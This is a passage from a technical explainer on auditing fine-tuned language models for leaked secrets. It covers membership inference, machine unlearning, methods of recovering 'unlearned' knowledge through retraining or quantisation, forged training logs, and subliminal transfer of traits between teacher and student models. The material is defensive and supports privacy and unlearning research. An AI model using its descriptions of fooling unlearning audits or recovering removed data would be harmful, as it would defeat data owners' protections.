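A poor score doesn't rule out a leak, because the auditor may have used a weak test. Steinke and colleagues tried their audit on an image model trained with differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how accurately anyone can guess whether a record was used in training. The guarantee allowed an auditor to be right up to about 98% of the time, but the audit could demonstrate only a leak equivalent to about 86%, even with access to the model's weights throughout training. According to *UniAud* (2025), one-run audits are much looser still when the auditor can only query the model, and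 may understate the risk.

Recent work has focused on better canaries. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that interfere less with one another. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes canaries to which the model assigns moderately low probability, and others made from two rare tokens that never appear next to each other in the real data.

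### Why an outsider cannot prove that a record was used

The coin flips also make it possible to calculate the chance of a false accusation, which most outsiders can't do. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that anyone who accuses a developer of using a record has to show how the model would have behaved without it, because that chance can't be calculated otherwise. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to train a large model again, so they have to find some other comparison.

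Records written after the model's training differ in date and subject from those it was trained on. Records from just before and just after the end of data collection are more alike, but comparing them works only for a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source earlier. An author could compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually less polished, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem by imagining that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias use the name so often.

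A few kinds of evidence can count as proof that a record was used in training. If a publisher hides a random nine-digit number in an article, a model that wasn't trained on the article has at most a 1% chance of ranking that number among the most likely 1% of all nine-digit numbers. A model that ranks it that high can therefore be accused with at most a 1% false positive rate. Getting the model to recite a long passage, as GEMA did with its song lyrics, also counts.

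The argument is convincing about proof, but it should give the agency little comfort, because a ministry trying to identify a thief can act on suspicion without persuading a judge. A test with an uncertain error rate may be enough to raise that suspicion.

A model's owner is much better placed than an outsider to measure the risk. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an owner who attacks its own model before deployment from one who must answer someone else's accusation. Before fine-tuning, the agency can set aside reports at random, so that members and non-members come from the same period and cover the same subjects. It can also train reference models with its exact settings. It should set aside many reports, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would expect ten false alarms from 10,000 reports but only one from 1,000, which is too few to measure the rate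 reliably.

Small numbers can also make a harmless result look alarming. Preen and Smith give a formula for the chance that random guessing would find as many members as the attack did before making the same number of mistakes. They also stress that evidence strong enough to block a model's release is different from evidence that a model is safe.

### How secret B survives a clean result

A model can reveal a secret even when no attacker could tell whether any one report containing it was in the training data. Suppose the agency runs these tests, and LiRA gives a ratio close to 1 for each of the 300 reports that contain secret B. The model could still answer correctly when the agency asks what weather stops the foreign radar.

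The two results are compatible, because leaving out one report doesn't remove a secret that is in 299 others. Each reference model trains on a random half of the collection, which includes about 150 of the reports on the radar. The chance that a given reference model trains on none of them is one in 2³⁰⁰. The reference models on both sides of the comparison have therefore had many chances to learn that heavy rain blinds the radar, so the secret's effect cancels out. The same would happen with much less repetition. If a fact were in ten reports, only about one reference model in 1,000 would train without it.

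Membership tests also depend on exact wording. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data, and the tests classified the altered versions as non-members with high confidence, even when the meaning was the same. The model's output could reveal the radar's weakness in new words that these tests would not connect with the reports.

Testing the reports as a group makes it easier to detect whether they were used in training. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models, but only when the tester combines evidence from many documents. If training on a report shifts its score by a fifth of a standard deviation, a test of that report alone would detect the shift about 0.2% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the scores of 300 reports varied independently,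 their average would shift by 3.5 of its own standard deviations. A test of the whole group, using reference models trained without any of the reports, would detect that shift about 65% of the time at the same false-positive rate. Scores for reports on the same radar wouldn't vary independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

Even a successful group test shows only that the agency used the reports. To find out whether the model learned B from them, the agency still has to ask both this model and the original about the radar.

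A canary audit can come closer to this if the auditor repeats the canaries. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated in the fine-tuning data at one of six frequencies, and another 1,000 that the model never trains on. The agency could adapt this design by inventing 40 facts about imaginary radars and flipping a coin to decide whether to include each one. It would write each included fact into 300 differently worded reports and then question the model about all 40. About 20 facts would be included, which would add about 6,000 invented reports to the collection. This is another reason to use a separate copy of the model.

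## Unlearning and how its success is checked

When tests show that a model has retained a secret, its owner can try to remove the secret by unlearning. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. That data is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. In the agency's case, the forget set is one report for secret A and 300 reports for secret B.

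### How close to retraining is close enough

Training a model twice on the same data gives slightly different weights, because the software shuffles the data at random. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare probabilities. A method is exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as retraining on the retain set alone would be, and approximate if the probabilities are merely close. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual way to define "close". For every set S of possible models,

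P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Here ε limits how far the probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small extra allowance.

Suppose S contains every model that ranks the correct town first as the safe house's location, and retraining without the report produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, unlearning may produce one at most 2.7 times in 1,000 runs. If ε is 7, the limit rises above 100%, so the guarantee would allow every unlearning run to produce such a model. The approximate methods used on large language models generally come with no guaranteed ε, so the models' owners have to rely on tests.

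Under this definition, an unlearned model should still answer a question about the forget set correctly if a retrained model would. Suppose the agency finds only 100 of the 300 reports on the radar and unlearns them perfectly. The result matches a model trained with the other 200, which would still retain the fact that heavy rain blinds the radar. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent, including what the model learned from reports that nobody listed. The two goals are the same only when the forget set includes every relevant example.

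Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would restrict the word "unlearning" to making a model match one retrained without the forget set, a precisely specified part of the training data. They object to its use for refusals, filters and other ways of controlling output. The dispute is partly about words, but a reviewer who is told that a model "has unlearned" secret B should ask which reports were in the forget set and which model the owner compared it with.

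### Three families of approximate method

The most direct methods reverse the training step. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a passage, whereas gradient ascent raises it, by replacing the weights θ with θ + η∇L(θ), where L is now the loss on the forget set. If this continues unchecked it wrecks the model, so engineers usually train on the retain set at the same time and minimise

−L(forget set) + α L(retain set)

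where α determines how strongly the method protects everything else. A related method, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model to make them less likely.

Other methods alter the model's activations. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations at certain layers in a random direction when the input resembles the forget set, and keeps them close to their old values for other text. The later layers then receive little usable information about the forget set. If this succeeds, the model gives a confused answer to a question about the safe house but still answers a question about the weather as usual.

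Engineers can also edit the weights more directly. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one method, in which they train a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, work out how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original. Knowledge editing overwrites a particular fact, so that the model names a different town. Engineers have to know a fact to overwrite it, so this method can't remove secrets that the agency hasn't noticed, such as the date of the unit's move.

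### Asking about the removed data

The simplest check is to ask the model questions about the forget set. This detects secrets that an ordinary user could get, and a correct answer that the original public model couldn't give is enough to rule out release. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the content is gone. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which rephrasing a question or asking it in another language often brought back supposedly forgotten content.

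The check also wrongly gives a perfect result to a model that refuses every question about the forget set, although a model that had never trained on those data would make reasonable guesses. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models about news articles and scored the answers for similarity to the correct ones. The model trained on the articles scored 63.9 out of 100, and a model retrained without them still scored 33.1. Plain gradient ascent reduced the score to zero, but it also reduced the score on the retain set to zero, so the model was useless.

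### Comparing with a retrained model

A model retrained without the data to be forgotten provides the target score for unlearning. TOFU, a widely used benchmark of invented facts, measures how much probability the unlearned and retrained models give to correct answers relative to wrong ones, then compares the two sets of results with a statistical test. This can detect both retained secrets and damage from excessive unlearning. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model, which turns it back into a test of whether the model outputs the answers.

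Unlearning is supposed to save the owner from retraining, and an agency that has already retrained its model without the forget set can release that model instead. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one therefore makes more sense as a trial of the method, on a smaller model or with a forget set chosen for the purpose, before someone uses the method where retraining is impossible.

A model can retain information about a subject even when its outputs almost perfectly match those of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the first model to copy the second's output probabilities in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they went on to train both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so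 its weights still held useful information about Korean that its outputs didn't show.

Comparing outputs therefore gives the agency much better evidence for granting query access than for handing over the weights. A partner who can only send questions is limited to the behaviour that the agency compared, whereas one who holds the weights can train the model further.

### Membership tests after unlearning

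Membership tests can be adapted to check unlearning by testing whether a record the model has unlearned can be told apart from one it never saw. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that most earlier studies used tests too weak to determine this.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of a photograph collection. They then ran each unlearning method 40 times per classifier, with different forget sets of 200 pictures, giving 10,240 unlearned models. A common test for whether a picture was used in training, which applies one rule to all pictures, was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% of the time after the two best methods. These methods looked nearly perfect, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers then adapted LiRA, which judges each picture separately.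 Against the same methods, LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the common test.

The difference was greater for language models. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which included invented private details, false answers and random strings, then tried to unlearn 100 planted examples at a time. The stronger test's accuracy stayed at or above 80% throughout, except on random strings. For those, unlearning worked best after two passes and then got worse, because further training raised their loss so much that they stood out again. The best stopping point varied between records, so no single setting suited them all.

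Unlearning can also expose other people's records. With each of the two best image methods, more than half of the pictures in the retain set became easier to identify as training data, probably because these methods keep training on the retain set. If the agency makes the model unlearn the report containing secret A, it should repeat its membership tests on the other 49,999 reports.

The agency could run the stronger test, because unlearning one report should add little to the compute needed to train the reference models. But the result would concern whether the report was in the training data. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates this kind of privacy, which depends on whether someone can tell that a record was once there, from whether unlearning has removed the record. A membership test that finds nothing could still miss secret B, for the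 reasons given earlier.

### Training the unlearned model again

Researchers can check for hidden information by training the unlearned model a little more and testing what it recovers. But training on a removed fact teaches it again, so the fact's return doesn't show that the model had retained it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. They unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the remaining facts from the model, this retraining would not bring them back.

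They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size as the agency's. Each set had 785 facts, of which 157 were for testing. They defined

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Most of the supposedly removed facts were therefore still in the weights.

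The agency's secrets entered its model through fine-tuning, and unlearning results were much better for facts learned that way. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods (training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set). Guessing among four options would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly every birthday, so little seems to have come back. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found, in models that handle both images and text, that knowledge from fine-tuning disappeared much more quickly during unlearning than knowledge from the original training. The paper suggests that isolated, invented facts are less entangled with a model's other knowledge.

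That is encouraging for secret A, a single fact from one report, but less so for secret B, which 300 reports connect with weather, aircraft and other radars. Unlearning can also hide fine-tuned facts rather than remove them. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then allowed unlearning to change only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The retraining test caught this case, but Deeb and Roger warn that it might miss a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model.

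Other studies found unlearning easy to reverse:

- *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that 16 or fewer training steps, on at most 128 examples, reliably undid leading methods. One method, TAR, mostly resisted, with only one of nine attacks raising its score on dangerous biology questions by more than 10 percentage points. Deeb and Roger note, however, that TAR's own developers had found it vulnerable to training with adapters.
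- In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models answered no questions about removed facts correctly after unlearning. Training them on 10% or 30% of the facts brought back a substantial share of the others.
- Nobody has to attack the model deliberately. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on school mathematics problems or news articles, neither of which had anything to do with the removed data, also reversed unlearning.

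A friendly partner that adapts the agency's model to its own work could therefore restore a secret without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

Newer methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), small changes to the weights can undo unlearning done with standard methods. More robust methods simulate the most damaging small change during unlearning and train the model to withstand it. Progress has been limited. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the lack of robustness as a critical problem with poorly understood causes. The method in *BLADE* (2026) received the best overall score of eight methods from an AI judge on one TOFU test, but its performance also dropped after one more training pass over the forget set.

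### Compressing the weights

The partner may also compress the model by quantisation to run it on cheaper hardware. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so it takes fewer bits to store. Going from 16 bits per weight to four would shrink the agency's model to about a quarter of its size. This routine step can undo unlearning without any further training.

Four-bit rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning methods make very small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit rounding then uses steps of 25, and everything between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning lowers a weight from 3 to 1, both values round to zero and the change is lost. Eight-bit rounding uses steps of about 1.6, so the two values remain different. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measured the changes made by two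 common methods and found that fewer than 1% of the updated weights had moved by at least half a four-bit step.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with six unlearning methods. Models unlearned with the methods that protected their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression made little difference. The table gives some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely a model's continuation matched the removed books and how well it answered questions about related material it was meant to keep.

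| Model | Removed text, uncompressed | Removed text, 4-bit | Other knowledge, uncompressed | Other knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
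| Negative preference optimisation plus training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |

When tested for recited text, gradient ascent with training on the retain set seems to survive compression fairly well, since its score of 17.9 is close to the retrained model's. But on questions about the novels, the same model's score rose from 2.9 to 33.7 after compression, nearly as high as the 36.8 of the compressed model that had never unlearned them. Testing only for recited text would have missed this increase.

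Making larger changes to fewer weights can help unlearning survive compression. Zhang and colleagues updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, in bigger steps. For the method that kept the model close to the original, this cut the score for recited text after compression from 75.6 to 16.4. But for another method, it cut the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. They also found the results very sensitive to the settings.

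Robustness to compression has improved since then. *KUDA* (2026) reports unlearning that held at eight and four bits, though four-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes using adapters. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a method that consistently reduced the recovery of unlearned material after four-bit compression and kept the model about as useful as other methods did.

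Adapters are not a dependable fix, however. In *DurableUn* (2026), the method with the best forgetting score, 0.008, also had the worst relative recovery, with the score rising 18.9-fold when the researchers compressed the adapter to four bits. The resulting score was still only about 0.15, so the ratio exaggerates the failure. The effect was also specific to their set-up, and models with the adapter merged in behaved differently. The agency should therefore test the exact form it plans to hand over, and compress it in the ways the partner is likely to. It should do the same to a model that never saw the reports, because compression can lower scores too. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, found that some measures of recited text dropped for many models after compression.

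### Moving the behaviour into fresh weights

The best case for unlearning comes from the second half of Lee and colleagues' study. If a model's old weights still hold hidden information, an engineer can train a new model without them. The researchers first used a standard method to suppress Korean in the bilingual model. They then used distillation, training a new model with random starting weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. When they later trained the new model on Korean, it learned far more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

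Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it, by computing

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α ranges from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation then repairs the model. More damage made it more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of full retraining on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, which is a real advantage when nobody can sort through the whole collection.

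The results were weaker on a more realistic model, Gemma 2 2B, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO made that knowledge harder to restore, but the model lost 4.88 percentage points on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. Some knowledge also remained recoverable, and distillation worked less well when the initial suppression had been poor.

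The savings don't matter to the agency, because they are measured against training a model from scratch and the agency only has to repeat the fine-tuning. The agency could make better use of the idea by suppressing the secrets in the fine-tuned model and distilling it into a fresh copy of the public original, which was never trained on the reports. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and their experiments concerned broad abilities rather than single facts. If the suppressed model still gave the right town a slightly raised probability, the new model could learn that from its outputs. The technique is more valuable to an owner whose sensitive data went into the original training, or who can't tell which documents to leave out.

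### Why the weights cannot prove what happened

Suppose the agency gives a reviewer a file of model weights and claims that the model has unlearned the report containing secret A. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of the weights could establish this, because training may produce the same weights with or without the report.

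Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that training averages gradients over a small batch of records. In a model with one weight, a batch of two reports with gradients of 3 and 1 has an average of 2, and so does a batch of two other reports with gradients of 2 each, so either batch changes the weight by the same amount. A dishonest owner could therefore go through the training log and replace each batch that contained the report to be unlearned with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient, which they call forging. An auditor who repeated the steps in the forged log would arrive at almost the same weights and might conclude that the report was never used, even though the owner had not changed the model.

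Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. An owner can show that it ran a particular algorithm, and an auditor can check that, but having weights close to those of a retrained model is not evidence that the model has unlearned the data.

Later work found the threat to be weaker in practice. In a model with billions of weights, a substitute batch has to match billions of averages at once. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries don't match closely enough and that a verifier can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, the chance of finding a suitable substitute by random sampling is extremely small. But *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes another kind of dishonest unlearning, based on retraining,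 that is extremely difficult to detect because it never explicitly uses the forbidden data to update the model.

The basic objection holds even if forging is impractical, because the formal definition compares the probabilities of different models, and a reviewer can't determine those probabilities from a single file. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical criterion that can be tested without one. The reviewer therefore needs records of the starting checkpoint, the reports in the forget set, the code and the settings. Where the owner can't reveal these, cryptography may help. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a way to prove that someone carried out an unlearning procedure correctly without disclosing the data, with protections against forging.

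What an audit can establish depends on the unlearning procedure, though. If the agency retrained the model without the report, a complete and honest log is enough to show that the report had no influence. A log of gradient ascent, however complete and honest, shows only that the agency ran it, and the recovery studies give little reason to assume that this removed the secret.

### Suppressing an answer and removing the information

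Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The answer to a question has been removed only if a different answer would not have made the weights after unlearning predictably different. In mathematical terms, the weights and the answer have zero mutual information.

Gradient ascent could fail this test on secret A even if the model never named the town again. The method lowers the probability of the town in the report. If the safe house had been in another town, the method would have lowered that town's probability instead, so the secret still affects the weights. A partner who compared the agency's model with the public original might find that 999 towns had roughly kept their ranks while one had dropped to the bottom. The measure of retained bits used earlier would be zero, because it counts only increases in probability. The agency also has to look for unusual falls in probability.

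Secret B can also survive by influencing how the model does other tasks. The agency might train its model to refuse any question about what weather stops the radar, and the model might refuse every rewording the testers try. Yet when a partner asks the same model to plan a flight past the radar, it could choose a night of heavy rain. Yoon and colleagues call this kind of lasting influence a derived capability, and point out that questions taken from the forget set won't reveal it. To remove B, the agency has to make the model match one trained on none of the 300 reports.

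## Retraining from a checkpoint that never saw the data

The surest way to get a model that matches one trained without the reports is to train one. The agency goes back to a clean checkpoint, repeats the fine-tuning without the sensitive material, and releases the new model. The case for release then rests on how the agency made the model, whatever the skill of its testers:

1. The checkpoint dates from before the model or any of its ancestors met the reports.
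2. Nothing derived from the reports entered the training that followed.
3. The file the agency releases is the file that this training produced.
4. Therefore the released model retains nothing from the reports.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because the final weights depend only on what goes into training:

θ = F(θ₀, D, h, s)

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, D is the new training data, h is the settings, and s is the random choices, such as the order of the data. If putting the safe house in a different town would have changed none of these four inputs, it would not have changed the weights either. The weights then have zero mutual information with secret A, which meets the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger use. A reviewer can check this by asking whether each input would be different if the secret were different.

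### What discarding the adapter achieves

If the agency trained an adapter and kept it in a separate file, it can go back to the clean checkpoint by leaving that file behind. It should still compare the base model with a fresh download, because some training recipes also change parts of the base, such as the values that represent each token. If engineers added codenames to the model's vocabulary, anyone who opened the vocabulary file could read them. Downloading the original model and its vocabulary file again avoids both problems.

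The partner then gets a model it could have downloaded itself. To offer something more useful, the agency has to train a new adapter, and what this removes depends on the training data. The table assumes that no report contains both secrets.

| What the agency releases | What it removes | What the partner goes without |
|---|---|---|
| The public original | Everything learned from the 50,000 reports | Every benefit of fine-tuning |
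| The original with an adapter trained on public military documents | The same, if nothing derived from the reports entered training | Skills that only the reports teach, such as spotting disguised arms cargoes |
| The original with an adapter trained on the other 49,699 reports | The report containing secret A and the 300 containing secret B | Very little, but the model may retain anything in the remaining reports |

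The last option protects A and B only if the agency found every report that contains them or hints at them. It makes sense for a partner cleared to see the other reports, but the partner in the example isn't cleared for any of them.

### Whether the checkpoint is clean

A date on a file is weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean. Anyone can change the date, and a report written in June may repeat a cable from January that engineers had already used to train an earlier model. The reviewer needs the earliest date the information existed in any form that could have reached training, and the checkpoint's lineage back to its first training run.

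This is difficult for a checkpoint from the agency's own archive but easy for the public original. The partner can already download that model, so releasing it again would give the partner nothing new, even if the developer's training data included a leaked report. The agency therefore has good reason to start from a public model, even if an internal checkpoint would produce a slightly better one.

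### How the reports can get back in

Few engineers would put the reports themselves into the new training data by mistake, but they could more easily let in something the sensitive model produced, such as synthetic text. Suppose the agency asks its fine-tuned model to write 50,000 invented reports and trains the new model on those. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much such text reveals. They planted repeated records in collections of film reviews and news articles, fine-tuned a model on each collection, and had it write a synthetic version. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text could detect which records had been in the training data with an AUC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news.

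One attack counts short word sequences in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how probable a given record is. The record's phrases tend to appear slightly more often if the model trained on it. The signal in the synthetic text was so much weaker than in the model itself that a canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be equally exposed. Strange canaries, which models memorise well, rarely surfaced in ordinary output, so an agency that planted only random strings would underestimate this leak. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* offers a way to compare the two leaks directly, by fine-tuning a second model on the synthetic text and running the same audit on both models.

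A distilled model memorises less of the training data than a directly trained one. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large "teacher" model on a million web passages, then trained a smaller "student" to copy its probabilities. The student memorised 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size fine-tuned directly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the directly trained model hadn't, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Training on text the teacher had written passed on 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as training on its probabilities. These results are of limited use to the agency because the student trained on the same passages as the teacher, so they don't show what would happen to a student that never saw them.

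Labels and scores can also carry information about records the student never saw. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise random data, in which no pattern connects one item with another. They trained students on the teachers' scores for some items and tested the students on the rest. The students did better than chance, and in some cases they had enough scores to reconstruct the teacher's whole behaviour and so got every held-out item right.

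The agency might use its sensitive model to sort public articles into "relevant" and "irrelevant", then train the new model on the relevant ones. Each label carries at most one bit, but 10,000 labels can carry 10,000 bits, and encoding secret A takes only about 10. The labels are more likely to leak the agency's interests. If the sensitive model picks every public article about rain and one foreign radar, the new model may learn secret B from public sources that nobody would otherwise have put together. An analyst who has read the reports and chooses the articles by hand could cause the same leak without a model.

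Training settings carry far less information. If engineers try 16 combinations of step size and training length and keep the one that scores best on the sensitive reports, their choice carries at most log₂ 16, or 4, bits. An honest choice is very unlikely to reveal anything about a particular town. A dishonest engineer could identify a town to someone outside by agreeing with them on a code in which each of 1,000 random seeds stands for a town. The agency can prevent this by fixing the settings and the seed before anyone looks at results on the reports.

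Merging weights is much worse. Engineers sometimes average two models to combine their strengths. If they mix 90% of the public original with 10% of the sensitive model, the partner can compute

(θ_merged − θ₀) / 0.1 = θ_sensitive − θ₀

and recover everything that fine-tuning changed, apart from rounding errors. If the other 90% comes from a private model, the partner can't do this sum, but the file still contains a tenth of the sensitive change.

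### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it isn't enough for a reviewer to remove anything that mentions a safe house or a radar from synthetic text before training. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, though the numbers had no visible connection with birds. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

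The effect largely depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model, and the numbers had no such effect on a student with a different base. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. When two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, whatever the text is about.

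Skills as well as preferences can pass this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions and removed any answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. They also used 50,000 examples to teach a teacher an arbitrary numerical rule. The student learned part of the rule from unrelated words, explaining 38% of the variation in the answers compared with the teacher's 92%. It learned the rule only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the words alone taught it the format of the answers but nothing useful about the rule.

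A student with a different base model didn't improve at counting letters, which fits the original condition. Other results from 2026 disagree about how strict that condition is:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two families of open models.
- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, their training data or their design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical rise among these was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.
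- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Llama student that trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher and then named the cat as its favourite animal in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%.

Training on numbers therefore seems to transfer a preference only weakly between different base models. Training on probabilities may transfer it more easily. When Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Some of this transfer came through the probabilities of the animals' names. In one pairing, removing those names from the training signal stopped nearly all of the transfer.

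The agency would be in the worst position, because its sensitive model and the replacement start from the same public original. These experiments mostly concern preferences and skills, so they don't show that a student would pick up the name of a town from one report. But they do make it unsafe to assume that screening the text prevents a sensitive skill from being passed on. Starting the replacement from a different family of models would help, but it would be simpler and safer to keep anything from the sensitive model out of the new training, including documents it has only tidied up or translated.

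### Making exact removal cheaper

Retraining from scratch costs too much for many owners, especially if they have to do it for every request to remove a record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes a way to prepare for such requests, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The owner divides the data into shards, trains a model on each one in isolation, and combines the models' answers by voting or averaging. To remove a record, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

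Slicing reduces the retraining work a little further. The owner divides each shard's data into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the model saved just before the record's slice was added. With five slices, and one pass over all the data so far after each addition, removing a record takes on average 73% of the work of retraining the shard's model from scratch.

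If the agency used 20 shards of 2,500 reports, removing the report that contains secret A would take about 4% of the original training. Sharding would save almost no training when removing secret B, which appears in 300 reports. Random sharding would put about 15 of them in each shard, and the chance that any shard had none is well below one in 100,000, so the agency would have to retrain all 20 models. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as a general weakness of the method. The agency could instead sort reports into shards by subject or clearance level, and discard the whole shard on foreign radars when it shares the model. This works if the agency can predict what it will need to remove, and if no radar report was put in the shard on shipping.

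SISA also makes the model less capable. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the resulting models "weak learners", since each trains on only a fraction of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks, but complex ones require other techniques, such as starting from a model already trained on something related. The agency's models all start from a capable original, so they should lose less capability. But running 20 models with 8 billion parameters each to answer every question would take a lot of computing power.

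Adapters reduce this cost. The agency can train one adapter per shard and release

θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₀) / 20

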